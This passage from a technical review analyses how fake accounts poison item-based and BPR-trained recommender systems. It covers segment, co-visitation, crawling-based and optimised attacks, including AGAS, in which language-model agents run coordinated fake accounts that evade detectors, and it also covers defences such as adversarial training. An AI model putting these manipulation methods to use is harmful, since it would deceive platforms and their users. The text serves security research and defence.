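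RandomBots that tried to demote films had the opposite effect on item-based CF, slightly raising the films' predicted ratings and increasing their number on a typical list by 333%, from about a quarter of a film to about one. Lam and Riedl could not explain this, but they found in small examples that an attack that raises an item's prediction for one user sometimes lowers it for another. The similarity formula may explain the result. A demoting RandomBot gives the target one star and rates everything else at random, so the films it rates low become slightly more similar to the target, regardless of what genuine users think of them. The target ends up with a fairly random set of neighbours, and its predicted rating moves towards the user's usual rating. This raises the prediction for an unpopular film, and three of the 22 targets had averages below two stars.

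The love/hate attack should fail for a similar reason. Its fake accounts give the target one star and a random set of fillers five stars. Williams found it one of the most effective ways to demote an item under user-based CF, where the one-star rating enters predictions directly. Under item-based CF, each account only makes the target slightly less similar to the fillers. An account with 49 fillers averages 4.92 stars, so it contributes −3.92 × 0.08, or about −0.3, for each filler. Even if such contributions removed some of the target's neighbours, the user's ratings of the remaining ones would still determine the prediction.

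The results fit less well with the idea that items with few ratings move most. In the user-based experiments, a film's number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the AverageBots increased its presence on lists, while in the item-based experiments the two were not correlated. How well liked a film was before the attack accounted for 85% of the variation in its item-based prediction shift. The cosine calculation describes one link, but a film's place on a list also depends on users' ratings of neighbouring films and the scores of every competing film. The fake accounts in these experiments also rated the entire catalogue instead of concentrating on a few useful links. Williams reports that items with few ratings are the most vulnerable, but says this about collaborative recommenders in general.

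Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based CF, partly because it seemed more resistant to fake accounts. A reviewer had suggested that the user-based method did badly only because it used too few neighbours (20), which let fake accounts displace genuine ones. When Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours, the user-based method became slightly easier to attack. Their advice was based on attacks aimed at all users at once, and they suspected that attacks aimed at particular groups would work better.

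### Attacking one group of users

Mobasher and colleagues tested that idea in 2005. They first confirmed the earlier finding on MovieLens-100K, using 50 target films, 50 test users and an item-based recommender with the same similarity measure and number of neighbours as Lam and Riedl's. The average and bandwagon attacks had little effect. Even with lists of 50 films, neither attack got the target film recommended to more than about 3% of the test users.

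The earlier favourite item attack is aimed at a single person. The fake accounts give top ratings to the item being promoted and to films the person is known to like, and the lowest rating to everything else. This worked against both user-based and item-based CF, but the attacker would have to know every victim's tastes and build new accounts for each. The segment attack applies the same idea to a group with similar tastes. For example, the author of a children's fantasy book could use fake accounts that give top ratings to both the book and the Harry Potter series, to reach the series' readers.

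The low ratings for the fillers make the attack effective. A fake account might give five stars to the target and three horror films, and one star to 46 other films. The target and the horror films are then each 3.68 above the account's average of 1.32, so the account contributes 3.68 × 3.68, or 13.5, to the similarity between the target and each horror film. An account in an average attack, whose own ratings average 3.6, would contribute about 0.4 for a horror film that the public rates 3.9. Each filler is 0.32 below the segment account's average and contributes −1.2 to its similarity with the target, which makes the target less similar to films outside the group.

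A few such accounts can outweigh genuine ratings. Suppose five people have rated both the target and The Shining, and each rated the target one star below their own average and The Shining one star above. The adjusted cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. Ten fake accounts add 135.4 to the numerator and to each sum of squares in the denominator, so the similarity becomes 130.4/140.4, or 0.93. Shrinkage with λ = 100 would reduce this to 0.11, which is still positive.

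The main experiment used a group of users who had given 4 or 5 stars to at least three of five horror films (Alien, Psycho, The Shining, Jaws and The Birds). Mobasher and colleagues took every combination of three films with at least 50 such fans, drew 50 of them at random and averaged the results. With fake accounts equal to 1% of the users, the target appeared on the horror fans' lists far more often than under the average attack. The effect on all users was modest. A second group, based on Harrison Ford films, gave similar results.

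Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues measured this effect in the same dataset in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*. About ten fake accounts raised the item-based predictions for horror fans by around 0.6 stars, enough to lift an average film from 3.6 to about 4.2. User-based predictions rose more, so item-based CF was still more resistant, but its advantage was much smaller than in the earlier experiments. Its predictions also kept rising as the researchers added more fake accounts.

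The weighted average helps explain why the attack works so well on this group. Its members gave 4 or 5 stars to the films that become the target's neighbours, so the upper limit on their predictions is high. A user who gave The Shining two stars gets a low prediction from the same link. This suits an attacker who wants to sell a horror film, since people who dislike the genre are unlikely to buy it. An average over all users therefore understates the harm to the targeted group, and a study that reports only that average could make item-based CF look safer than it is.

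The attack works even when the target group is loosely defined. Mobasher and colleagues compared users who had liked at least one, two or three of the five horror films, using lists of 17. The effect grew with the number of films liked, but it was already strong among users who had liked at least two. The attacker also doesn't need the site's data. The researchers took their five films from public lists of popular horror films and thrillers.

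Item-based CF therefore lost its reputation as a safe choice, although it remained harder than user-based CF to attack with fake accounts aimed at all users. The group's 2007 article, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, concluded that both methods are highly vulnerable to specific attacks and that combining several methods may make recommenders more robust. These experiments used small film datasets with dense ratings, and test users chosen because they fitted the attack. They show what a well-aimed attack can do to a vulnerable group, but not how large such a group would be on a shopping site.

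### Influential items and fake visits

An attacker can also choose items for their influence on the similarity table instead of their appeal to one group. Seminario and Wilson (2014), in *Attacking Item-Based Recommender Systems with Power Items*, call these power items. They tried several ways to find them, including counting how many other items have a given item among their nearest neighbours and adding up an item's similarities to all other items. Their earlier attack, which imitated influential users, had worked on user-based CF and a matrix factorisation model but not on item-based CF. The power item attack worked on all three when each fake account promoted several targets. The earlier attack's failure is consistent with how item-based CF works, since it doesn't use similarities between users and so gives influential users no special role.

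Some recommenders do not need ratings. A shop that lists what other customers also viewed can count how often people visit two pages in the same session, and anyone can add to that count by opening the two pages one after the other. Suppose Dracula's page lists the ten books most often viewed with it, and the tenth has 60 shared visits. Gull needs 61 to replace it. On the page of a little-known novel whose tenth book has three shared visits, Gull needs only four, but far fewer people will see it there.

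Something similar happened at Amazon in 2002, as CNET reported that December. The page for a spiritual guide by the American television preacher Pat Robertson listed a sex manual for gay men among the items that its visitors had also shopped for. Amazon investigated and found that ordinary shopping had not produced the link. A loosely organised group of people had repeatedly viewed the two books in sequence to embarrass Robertson. No seller stood to gain much, but the same method would have worked equally well for promotion.

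Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied the method systematically. They assumed an attacker who can make only a limited number of fake visits and must decide which pages to link to the target and how many visits to use on each. They treated this choice as a linear optimisation problem, which balances the number of people who see a page against the visits needed to get onto its list. They then tested the attack on live services, including YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, so their results are some of the strongest evidence that similarity-based recommendations can be manipulated in practice. However, a list of related pages is simpler than a personal top-N list, because it depends on the page a visitor is looking at and does not need to combine evidence from the visitor's whole history.

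### What an attacker can learn by crawling

Many attacks assume that the attacker has the whole rating matrix. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues asked whether an outsider could collect enough of it from a site's public pages. Their attacker starts with no data and runs a crawler, a program that visits user and item pages one after another and records the ratings on them. Sites try to block crawlers, so the researchers stopped the crawl after 0.5% of the pages.

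The researchers used the crawled ratings to build random, average and two kinds of bandwagon accounts, as well as sampling accounts, which copy a real user's ratings and add a top rating for the target. They added 5% as many fake accounts as there were users, and chose each target from the second-most-popular fifth of the catalogue. They attacked a nearest-neighbour recommender with 40 neighbours, and compared accounts built from the crawled ratings with accounts built from all the ratings.

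Using data from the best crawling strategies, the attacker could identify up to 65% of an item's or user's nearest neighbours on a mid-size dataset and up to 90% on a small one, but the attacks mostly failed. On the larger datasets, no attack built from crawled data succeeded, even with fake accounts equal to 5% of users (almost 7,000 on MovieLens-20M). On BookCrossing, a sparse set of book ratings with 1,891 users and 17,631 books, no attack worked even with the full data. The exception was FilmTrust, a small film site with 1,507 users, where nearly every crawling strategy supplied enough information for an attack to succeed.

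The size and density of the datasets probably account for much of this. On the three smaller datasets for which Aiolli and colleagues report details, the attacks raised the target's predicted rating by about one star, but this was usually not enough to put it in the top ten. A large catalogue has more items competing for those places, and in sparse data a genuine user is less likely to have rated any of the items that the fake accounts linked to the target.

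The failure is weaker evidence about item-based CF than about broad attacks in general, because Aiolli and colleagues do not specify whether their recommender compared users or items, and they did not test a segment attack. A segment attack aimed at horror fans needs the names of a few films they like, which an attacker can find without crawling the site.

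## How fake interactions change a model trained with BPR

Unlike item-based CF, BPR-MF learns a vector for each fake account, as it does for each genuine customer. The fake account then affects genuine customers through the item vectors, which all accounts share.

### From a fake account to Ana's list

Suppose Gull's author opens an account in the version of the bookshop that keeps only ratings of 4 and 5, and chooses Gull, Dracula and Frankenstein. The account's vector starts at random. Whenever training draws the account with Dracula as the observed book, the update moves the account's vector towards Dracula's and away from that of a random book the account did not choose. Ben also chose Dracula and Frankenstein, so similar updates shaped his vector, and the two accounts' vectors end up pointing in roughly the same direction. The fillers, Dracula and Frankenstein, have therefore placed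 the fake account among readers of Gothic novels.

Training also samples the account with Gull as the observed book, and this update moves Gull's vector towards the account's. Suppose the account's vector is (1.0, −0.2), Gull's is still (0, 0), and the unobserved book is Persuasion, whose vector is (−0.4, 1.1). Gull scores 0.62 higher than Persuasion for this account, so the model gives the wrong order a probability of 0.35. With a step size of 0.1, Gull's vector moves to (0.035, −0.007) and its item bias rises by 0.035. The next table shows how this step changes Gull's score for two genuine customers.

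| | Customer's vector | Change from Gull's vector | Change from Gull's bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1.2, −0.3) | +0.044 | +0.035 | +0.079 |
| Cleo | (−0.4, 1.2) | −0.022 | +0.035 | +0.013 |

The change to Gull's vector raises its score for readers of Gothic fiction and lowers it for readers of Jane Austen, while the change to its bias raises its score for everyone. The step did not change Ana's record or her vector.

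Training on genuine customers has the opposite effect. Ana has not chosen Gull, so training sometimes draws her with Dracula as the observed book and Gull as the unobserved one. If Dracula's score for her is 1.15 above Gull's, one such draw lowers Gull's score for her by about 0.06, which cancels three-quarters of the fake account's gain. Cleo's draws move Gull's vector away from the Austen readers, which in this example moves it slightly closer to Ana's. The changes to Gull's vector therefore partly cancel out because they point in different directions, but every one of these draws lowers Gull's bias, so those reductions add up.

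### Counting the draws

The balance between the two forces depends on how often training draws the target as the observed item and how often as the unobserved one. In a catalogue of 3,952 items with 1,000,000 recorded interactions, about the size of MovieLens-1M, a pass of one training step per interaction draws 1,000,000 unobserved items. Under uniform sampling, each item is therefore drawn as unobserved about 1,000,000 / 3,952 = 253 times per pass, regardless of its popularity. An item with 20 raters is drawn as the observed item only 20 times.

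Now add 60 fake accounts, about 1% of MovieLens-1M's users, each choosing the target and 50 fillers.

| Draws of the target per pass | As observed item | As unobserved item, uniform sampling | As unobserved item, popularity sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 253 | 20 |
| After the attack | 80 | 254 | 80 |

With uniform sampling, the attack quadruples the upward draws and leaves the downward ones almost unchanged. The draws don't all carry equal weight, since a step is larger when the model has the pair in the wrong order. A simplified case shows where training would settle. Suppose every other item scores 0 for everyone, the target has only a bias $b$, and there is no penalty on large values. With $P$ draws as the observed item and $N$ as the unobserved one, the upward and downward steps balance when

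$$P\,\sigma(-b) = N\,\sigma(b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \ln\frac{P}{N}.$$

The 60 fake accounts would raise the target's bias from −2.5 to −1.2. They would raise the bias of a film with 3,000 raters, which is about +2.5, by only 0.02. The fake accounts thus add far more to the score of an obscure item, but they leave it below the average item and far below the bestsellers. Raising the target's bias to the average would take about 234 fake accounts. To reach anyone's top-N list with fewer, the attacker has to rely on the item's vector and aim at a group of users with similar tastes.

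Popularity sampling weakens the lift that fake interactions give the target's bias. If the sampler draws items in proportion to their number of users, including fake ones, the target's unobserved draws rise from 20 to 80, in proportion to its observed draws, and its bias gains nothing. If popularity is instead raised to an exponent $\beta$, the gain in this simplified case is $(1-\beta)\ln 4$. That is 1.39 for uniform sampling ($\beta = 0$) and 1.25 for the exponent of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, so their version would give little protection. Adaptive sampling should resist the attack more strongly as it succeeds, because training draws Gull as an unobserved item for Ana more often once it climbs her ranking.

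These calculations assume an idealised catalogue, but they are a reason to check which sampler a robustness study used. A BPR model without item biases would also lose most of the lift that applies to all users, although user vectors that share a common direction could supply some of it.

### Aiming at a cluster of users

The closest experimental work on this route, Shams and Leith's *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2024), uses squared error on star ratings. Its recommender groups users with similar vectors and gives each group one shared set of predictions. The attacker knows the group's average rating of each item. The fake accounts rate the filler items close to those averages, which gets them into the group, and give the target item the highest rating. This attack is similar to the segment attack but targets groups that the recommender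 forms itself.

To find out which vectors the attack works through, they held either the user or the item vectors fixed and updated the other set. With the item vectors fixed, no genuine user's vector changed, because it depends only on that user's own ratings and the vectors of the items rated. The attack could then work only by shifting the group's average vector, which has little effect when genuine members far outnumber the fake ones. With the user vectors fixed, the target item's vector moved substantially. Targets with few ratings from the attacked group were the most exposed, whatever the group's size.

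Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, give the size of the move. If $V$ is the target's vector, the new ratings $y$ come from users whose vectors form the columns of $X$, and $A$ summarises the vectors of the earlier raters plus the penalty, then

$$\hat V - V = A^{-1}X\left(I + X^{\top}A^{-1}X\right)^{-1}\left(y - X^{\top}V\right).$$

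The last bracket is the gap between the ratings the accounts gave and those the model expected, so an item that the group already rates highly barely moves. With one-dimensional vectors all equal to 1, the formula reduces to

$$\hat V - V = \frac{m}{n + \lambda + m}\,(y - V)$$

for $n$ genuine raters, $m$ fake ones and a penalty of $\lambda$. Sixty fake fives, for an item that the model expects to get a 3, would raise its prediction by 1.5 stars if it had 20 genuine raters and by 0.06 if it had 2,000 (with $\lambda = 1$). In their test on MovieLens-100K, an item that started with no ratings settled down after about 100 genuine ones.

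Raising an item's score in one group can also lower it in another. In their example, one group has the vector (1, −1), a second has (−1, 1), and the target item sits at (0, 1). An attack on the first group that moves the target to (1, 0) raises its score there from −1 to +1 and lowers it in the second group from +1 to −1. The researchers use this side effect to detect attacks. They measure how far each new block of ratings moves an item relative to a reference group and discard blocks that move it too far.

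The same geometry applies to BPR, since a positive draw also adds a multiple of the fake account's vector to the target's. The exposure of rarely rated items carries over only partly. Squared error on star ratings ignores blanks, so users who have not rated the target do not pull on its vector, whereas BPR can draw any of those blanks as a comparison that pushes the target down. WRMF lies in between, because it trains on the blanks with a lower weight. If an observed choice counts 20 times as much as a blank, an item with 20 raters among 6,040 users has a total weight of 400 pulling it up and 6,020 pulling it down. This ratio of 1 to 15 is close to the 1 to 13 of BPR's draws in the catalogue above. Unlike a squared-error step, which keeps growing with the error, a BPR step has an upper limit, because the probability of the wrong order cannot exceed 1.

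### Computing the fake accounts

An attacker with the data can choose the fillers by optimisation. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as a two-level problem. If $X$ is the genuine data, $\hat X$ the fake accounts' choices and $\theta$ the surrogate model's parameters, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat X}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\big[L_{\text{train}}(X,\theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\theta)\big].$$

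The outer loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when genuine users' scores for the target item exceed their scores for other items. The inner problem is ordinary training on the poisoned data. Any change to a fake account alters the trained model, so the attacker must solve the inner problem again to evaluate each change. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since 100 fake accounts and 300 items allow $2^{30{,}000}$ different sets of fake interactions.

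Tang and colleagues instead improve the accounts step by step:

1. Start with some fake accounts and train the surrogate on the combined data.
2. Compute how a small change in each fake choice would alter the outer loss.
3. Adjust the choices in the direction that helps the target, then round each one to "chosen" or "not chosen".
4. Retrain the surrogate and repeat.

The second step takes a lot of memory and computing time. A fake interaction affects the outer loss mainly through the trained parameters, so the attacker has to trace its influence back through every training update. This requires storing the parameters after each update, and both the memory and the additional computing time grow in proportion to the number of updates. In a test on synthetic data, Tang and colleagues used 100 training updates in each of 50 rounds. An attacker with a BPR surrogate would have to trace through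 many more updates, since a single pass through a million interactions takes 488 with batches of 2,048 triples.

Earlier attacks reduced computation by treating the trained parameters as independent of the fake accounts. Tang and colleagues show that this leaves out a large part of the effect. Their alternative, which also takes less computation than the full calculation, traces the influence through only the last few updates. In the synthetic data, tracing back through the last 5% of updates gave the target a hit ratio of 0.368, compared with 0.568 for the full calculation.

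They then attacked models trained on Gowalla, a set of check-ins at 14,000 venues by 13,100 users. They added 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users, built against a WRMF surrogate. Each attack promoted five venues together, and a user counted as a hit if any of the five reached their top 50. The table gives the percentage of users with a hit before and after the attack.

| Popularity of the target venues | WRMF | CML | Item-based CF |
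|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.14 → 14.05 | 11.59 → 15.95 | 14.98 → 25.54 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 3.45 → 5.90 | 2.51 → 4.82 | 2.18 → 8.07 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.70 → 2.87 | 1.01 → 2.52 | 1.67 → 2.27 |
| Bottom half | 0.05 → 1.83 | 0.19 → 1.74 | 0.69 → 1.94 |

Tang and colleagues call the weak results for little-clicked venues a limitation of the attack, and suggest that these venues' vectors lie farther from those of genuine users. The results also fit the draw count. On WRMF, an obscure venue's exposure grew more than thirtyfold but ended at under 2% of users because it started so low. The pattern doesn't hold for NCF, the neural model, where the least popular venues gained 1.6 percentage points and the most popular gained 0.8.

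None of the six models they attacked was BPR-MF. The closest is CML, which places users and items in the same space and trains on pairs, pulling chosen items nearer to the user than unchosen ones by a margin. CML scores items by distance instead of a dot product, yet the attack worked about as well on it as on WRMF. The fake accounts would therefore probably also work on BPR, as those of Xie and colleagues did at half strength.

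The optimised accounts were hard to spot by venue popularity, because the venues they chose nearly matched those of genuine users in popularity. However, they stood out in the vectors that Mult-VAE learned, so a platform might find them by training a second kind of model and looking for clusters.

### Does factorisation resist attack?

Some researchers argued that compressed models themselves protected against fake accounts. In 2006 Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig reported that model-based collaborative filtering withstood such accounts better than methods that compare users or items directly. Cheng and Hurley replied in 2010 that this result might reflect the attacks more than the models, because the attacks were designed to exploit similarities between neighbours, not the weaknesses of a learned model. Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, describe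 this exchange and try to settle it mathematically.

They study a matrix factorisation fitted to star ratings by squared error, and assume that genuine users' ratings follow $r$ underlying factors. A "targeted" attack, in their sense, uses accounts that look genuine except for their ratings of a few items. A "mass" attack uses accounts whose ratings depart from the genuine pattern almost everywhere, as in the random and love/hate attacks. For targeted attacks, they prove that with high probability the root mean square error over the whole matrix satisfies

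$$\text{RMSE} \le 4k\sqrt{\frac{s\,n_f}{|\Omega|}} + Ck\left(\frac{(n+n_f)\,r\log(n+n_f)}{|\Omega|}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here ratings run from $-k$ to $+k$, and $s$ is the number of items each fake account rates dishonestly. There are $n_f$ fake accounts, $n$ genuine accounts and $|\Omega|$ ratings, and $C$ is a constant. The second term comes from the limited number of ratings and would remain without any attack. The first term measures the harm from the fake accounts and stays small when $s$ is small. In a mass attack, $s$ can be as large as the catalogue, which makes the bound useless.

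Wang and Xu conclude that factorisation is robust to targeted attacks, including the average, bandwagon and segment attacks. Including the segment attack is doubtful, because its accounts give the lowest rating to all their random fillers and so may not resemble any genuine user. A bigger problem is that the paper measures harm by the error averaged over all films. With 60 fake accounts, one dishonest rating each, a million ratings and a five-star scale ($k = 2$), the first term of the guarantee is 0.062 stars. An attack that raised one film's prediction by 3.9 stars for every user would also add only 0.062 to the error averaged over 3,952 films, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a completely successful attack.

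A theoretical analysis of mass attacks shows that genuine users still get acceptable predictions if there are few enough fake accounts. The limit is at most $\sqrt{n}/r$, where $n$ is the number of users and $r$ the number of factors, and it is lower when some factors matter much more than others. For 6,040 users and ten factors, it is below eight accounts. The accompanying simulations, which used a synthetic matrix of 1,000 users and 1,000 items, agreed with the theory. The average error stayed low as targeted attackers joined but rose sharply as random ones did.

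The dispute began three years before BPR existed. The 2012 proof depends on squared error and star ratings, so its conclusion does not transfer to BPR-MF. Cheng and Hurley's objection applies to any training objective because it concerns how researchers design attacks. The optimised attacks of 2020 support their objection, since fake accounts designed to attack a factorisation model worked on several learned models.

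### Attacks with a handful of accounts

*IndirectAD*, the low-budget attack by Mao and colleagues, avoids the weakness on unpopular targets by also promoting a second item, called the trigger. The attacker tests each candidate trigger on a WRMF surrogate and picks the one that becomes easiest to promote after a single optimisation step. The fake accounts interact with both the trigger and the target, and the optimisation promotes the two together with equal weight. Users who come to like the trigger should then see the target, because the model has learned to associate the two items. Testing all 20,679 books in the Amazon data took nearly three and a half hours, while testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept about 95% of the effect.

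A ratio of 0.05% meant only five fake accounts on the Amazon book data, seven on data from the games platform Steam and one on MovieLens-1M. The next table gives the percentage of targeted users who saw the target in their top 20 when the recommender was WRMF.

| | No attack | *IndirectAD*, 0.05% | No attack | *IndirectAD*, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Steam | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
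| MovieLens-1M | 5.82 | 6.20 | 5.36 | 6.51 |

The two "no attack" columns should hold the same figures, because neither includes fake accounts. On MovieLens-1M they differ by 0.46 points, more than the 0.38 points that the single fake account appeared to add, so that gain could be noise. The book figures are more convincing because they started from zero, but they cover very few people. All of them are multiples of 0.095%, which fits a target group of 1,050 readers, so 0.38% would be four readers reached by five fake accounts. The readers in the target group had similar tastes. When the attacker aimed at a random third of the users instead, the 0.05% attack reached 0.012% of them.

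None of the three recommenders in these tests was trained with BPR, but the number of times BPR would sample each item suggests how it would respond. The Amazon data has 172,066 interactions for 20,679 books, so uniform sampling would draw each book as unobserved only about eight times per pass. Five fake accounts that each interacted with the same book would add five draws that raise its score, which is a large number relative to eight. In the MovieLens-1M data, each film would be drawn as unobserved 233 times per pass, so one extra account would have little effect. Sparse catalogues should therefore be much easier to attack with a few fake accounts.

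Planting the same pair of items in every fake account makes the accounts easier to detect. At a ratio of 0.1%, a simple detector that scored accounts by how often their items occur together gave a random fake account a higher score than a random genuine one 72% of the time. When only 30% of the fake accounts held both items, this fell to 61%, but the attack's reach also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40% of users. An existing detector called Catch the Black Sheep reached at most 22% on this measure, which Mao and colleagues present as a sign that the attack is hard to detect. However, a score so far below 50% means the detector usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones, and a platform that noticed this could reverse the scores.

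### Groups of agents against BPR-MF

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on BPR-MF. It presents AGAS, a system in which language models run the fake accounts and a coordinating agent gives each account a role in every round. Some accounts explore by rating a few ordinary items, some build up a harmless history, some promote the target item and some stay idle. The coordinator tracks the target's rank in the lists that the platform shows to the fake accounts. It slows down when the platform seems to be discarding ratings, and replaces accounts that start to look suspicious.

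The coordinator also uses the early rounds to identify the type of recommender. If direct ratings of the target improve its rank, the coordinator assumes a model like matrix factorisation and keeps promoting the target that way. Otherwise it assumes a graph model and looks for items that connect the target to genuine users. After 18 rounds, the researchers trained the recommender from scratch on the poisoned data. The table shows the percentage of test users with an unpopular target in their top ten, for matrix factorisation trained with BPR.

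| | MovieLens-100K | Amazon | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Random attack | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Bandwagon attack | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Best other attack | 1.36 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| AGAS | 4.00 | 1.61 | 1.82 |

Even the random attack multiplied the target's exposure by two or three, as expected from a method in which every interaction with the target lifts it a little. AGAS multiplied it by 22 to 40. All the attacks were allowed the same number of fake accounts, and a campaign took about 24 minutes. In MovieLens-100K, 4% of the users is about 38 people.

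AGAS's lead over rival attacks may be smaller than the table suggests. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two other attacks that use language models, running the attacks with different language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15% of users and the better rival reached 3.52%, a lead of 18%, compared with the threefold gap in the table. All three attacks were more effective with stronger language models, and AGAS reached 2.24% of users with the small Gemma 2 2B.

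AGAS also defeated the detectors the researchers tried. On MovieLens-100K, a detector that examines the statistics of individual profiles classified 39% of accounts correctly under AGAS, compared with 92% under the rival attack that lowered its accuracy most.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Poisoning works on BPR-MF by moving vectors, so one defence is to train a model whose rankings survive small movements. Adversarial training does this by adding a second loss, computed after shifting the vectors in the most harmful direction:

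$$L_{\text{total}}(\Theta) = L(\Theta) + \lambda\,L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta).$$

Here $L$ is the BPR loss, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second loss. The training procedure first runs normally for several passes. Then, for each triple, it finds the shift that most reduces the observed item's lead over the unobserved one, and updates the model using both the shifted and the unshifted vectors. The best-known version is Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), from 2018.

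Adversarial training could help because it would strengthen the BPR steps of genuine users, whose preferences the model has mostly learned already, by a larger factor than those of fake accounts. Suppose a genuine user's chosen book leads Gull by 3, which gives a step weight of 0.047. If the worst shift narrows the lead to 2, the second loss adds 0.119, and the total downward push on Gull becomes 3.5 times as strong. For a fake account where Gull trails by 1, the step weight is 0.73. Widening the deficit to 2 adds 0.88, which makes the upward push only 2.2 times as strong.

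In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified recommender with one item and a loss simpler than BPR's. They proved that one more pass of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more pass of ordinary training, with or without fake accounts, as long as the shift stays under a limit. The limit is higher for users with longer vectors, so their method, PamaCF, allows those users larger shifts. A user whose vector has the average length gets half the maximum shift, and one with a vector twice as long gets 73% of it.

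They described the procedure for the BPR loss and tested it on matrix factorisation, presumably trained with that loss. The targets were unpopular items that were on nobody's top-50 list before the attack. The table gives the percentage of genuine users who saw the target afterwards.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, optimised attack of Tang and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
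| Yelp, optimised attack of Tang and colleagues | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.045 |
| MIND news, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| MIND news, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.016 |

PamaCF cut the attackers' reach by 50% to 90% in these cases. APR was unreliable. On the news data it more than doubled the success of the random attack, a change well outside the variation between runs, though its apparent failures on Gowalla were within that variation. Even without a defence, the attacks put the target in front of fewer than one user in 400, so these results don't show whether PamaCF would work against stronger attacks.

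PamaCF also made recommendations more accurate. On Gowalla without an attack, it raised recall from 11.35% to 13.48% and nDCG from 7.16% to 10.94%, both for lists of 20. The 53% gain in nDCG is so large that the undefended model was probably poorly trained. The undefended model's nDCG even rose to 8.17% when Zhang and colleagues added fake accounts from one of the optimised attacks. On Yelp, PamaCF's gain was a more ordinary 11%.

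## The two algorithms under the same tests

Fake accounts alter the table of item similarities in item-based CF and move vectors that all users share in BPR-MF. The same attack should therefore affect the two algorithms differently.

| | Item-based CF | BPR-MF |
|---|---|---|
| Items that are easiest to push | Items with few raters, mainly under plain cosine | Items with few raters, mainly in sparse data |
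| Users an attack reaches | Those who chose the items that the fake accounts link to the target | Those whose vectors point the same way as the fake accounts' vectors, with a small lift for everyone else |
| Fillers that matter | The few items that many of the accounts rate together with the target | Any set that places the accounts among the intended users |
| Effect of random fillers | Almost none | A small lift through the item bias |

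If the table is right, fake accounts with random filler items should help the attacker a little on BPR-MF and hardly at all on item-based CF, while fake accounts that rate a group of closely related items should work on both. Few researchers have tested both recommenders with the same fake accounts, so some of the evidence comes from algorithms similar to item-based CF.

### Identical attacks on three recommenders

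The most direct comparison is *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019), which applied the same shilling attacks to item-based CF (under the name Item-kNN), BPR-MF and BPR-SLIM on Yelp and MovieLens data. BPR-SLIM scores items from a table of item-to-item weights, as item-based CF does, but learns the weights by BPR training.

BPR-MF was the least affected of the three models when the researchers varied the type of attack and the class of user, while item-based CF and BPR-SLIM behaved alike. BPR-SLIM has the same training objective as BPR-MF and the same structure as item-based CF, so this suggests that a model's structure affects its response to fake accounts more than its objective does. One study on two datasets is weak evidence for such a general claim, but few other experiments separate the two factors.

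On Yelp, users with few ratings resisted the attacks better than very active users, but on MovieLens the reverse was true. In item-based CF, two opposing effects could explain this. Someone with few ratings probably hasn't rated any of the items that the fake accounts link to the target, so the attack doesn't affect them. But if they have rated one, that link dominates their prediction, whereas an active user has many genuine links to dilute it. Every MovieLens user has rated at least 20 films, so the attack is less likely to miss them completely, and the second effect could outweigh the first.

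### Accounts built for a neighbour method

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, built an attack called UNAttack for neighbour methods and then tried the same fake accounts on BPR-MF. The neighbour method was user-based CF, not item-based CF.

UNAttack designs one fake account $f$ at a time. For each genuine user $u$ who has not rated the target $t$, it tries to make this quantity small:

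$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{v \in S_u}\sigma(s_{uv}-s_{uf}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i \in L_u}\sigma(p_{ui}-p_{ut}).$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of the user's 30 nearest neighbours, $L_u$ is the user's list, $s$ is a similarity, $p$ is a predicted score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The first sum shrinks as the fake account becomes more similar to the user than the genuine neighbours are. The second shrinks as the target's score rises above those of the items on the list. The attacker gives the target the top rating and keeps the items with the highest values as fillers, using as many fillers as a typical user has ratings. The attacker draws each filler's rating at random around that item's average, so the account looks ordinary.

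Chen and colleagues compared UNAttack with random accounts and with a version of the co-visitation attack from *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks*. The fake accounts in this version rate items that genuine users often rate together with the target, so they are the closest in this experiment to accounts built for item-based CF. The table gives the percentage of users who had the target in their top 20 when there was one fake account for every 100 genuine users.

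| | User-based CF | BPR-MF |
|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, no attack | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| FilmTrust, random | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| FilmTrust, co-visitation | 1.02 | 19.39 |
| FilmTrust, UNAttack | 8.81 | 22.66 |
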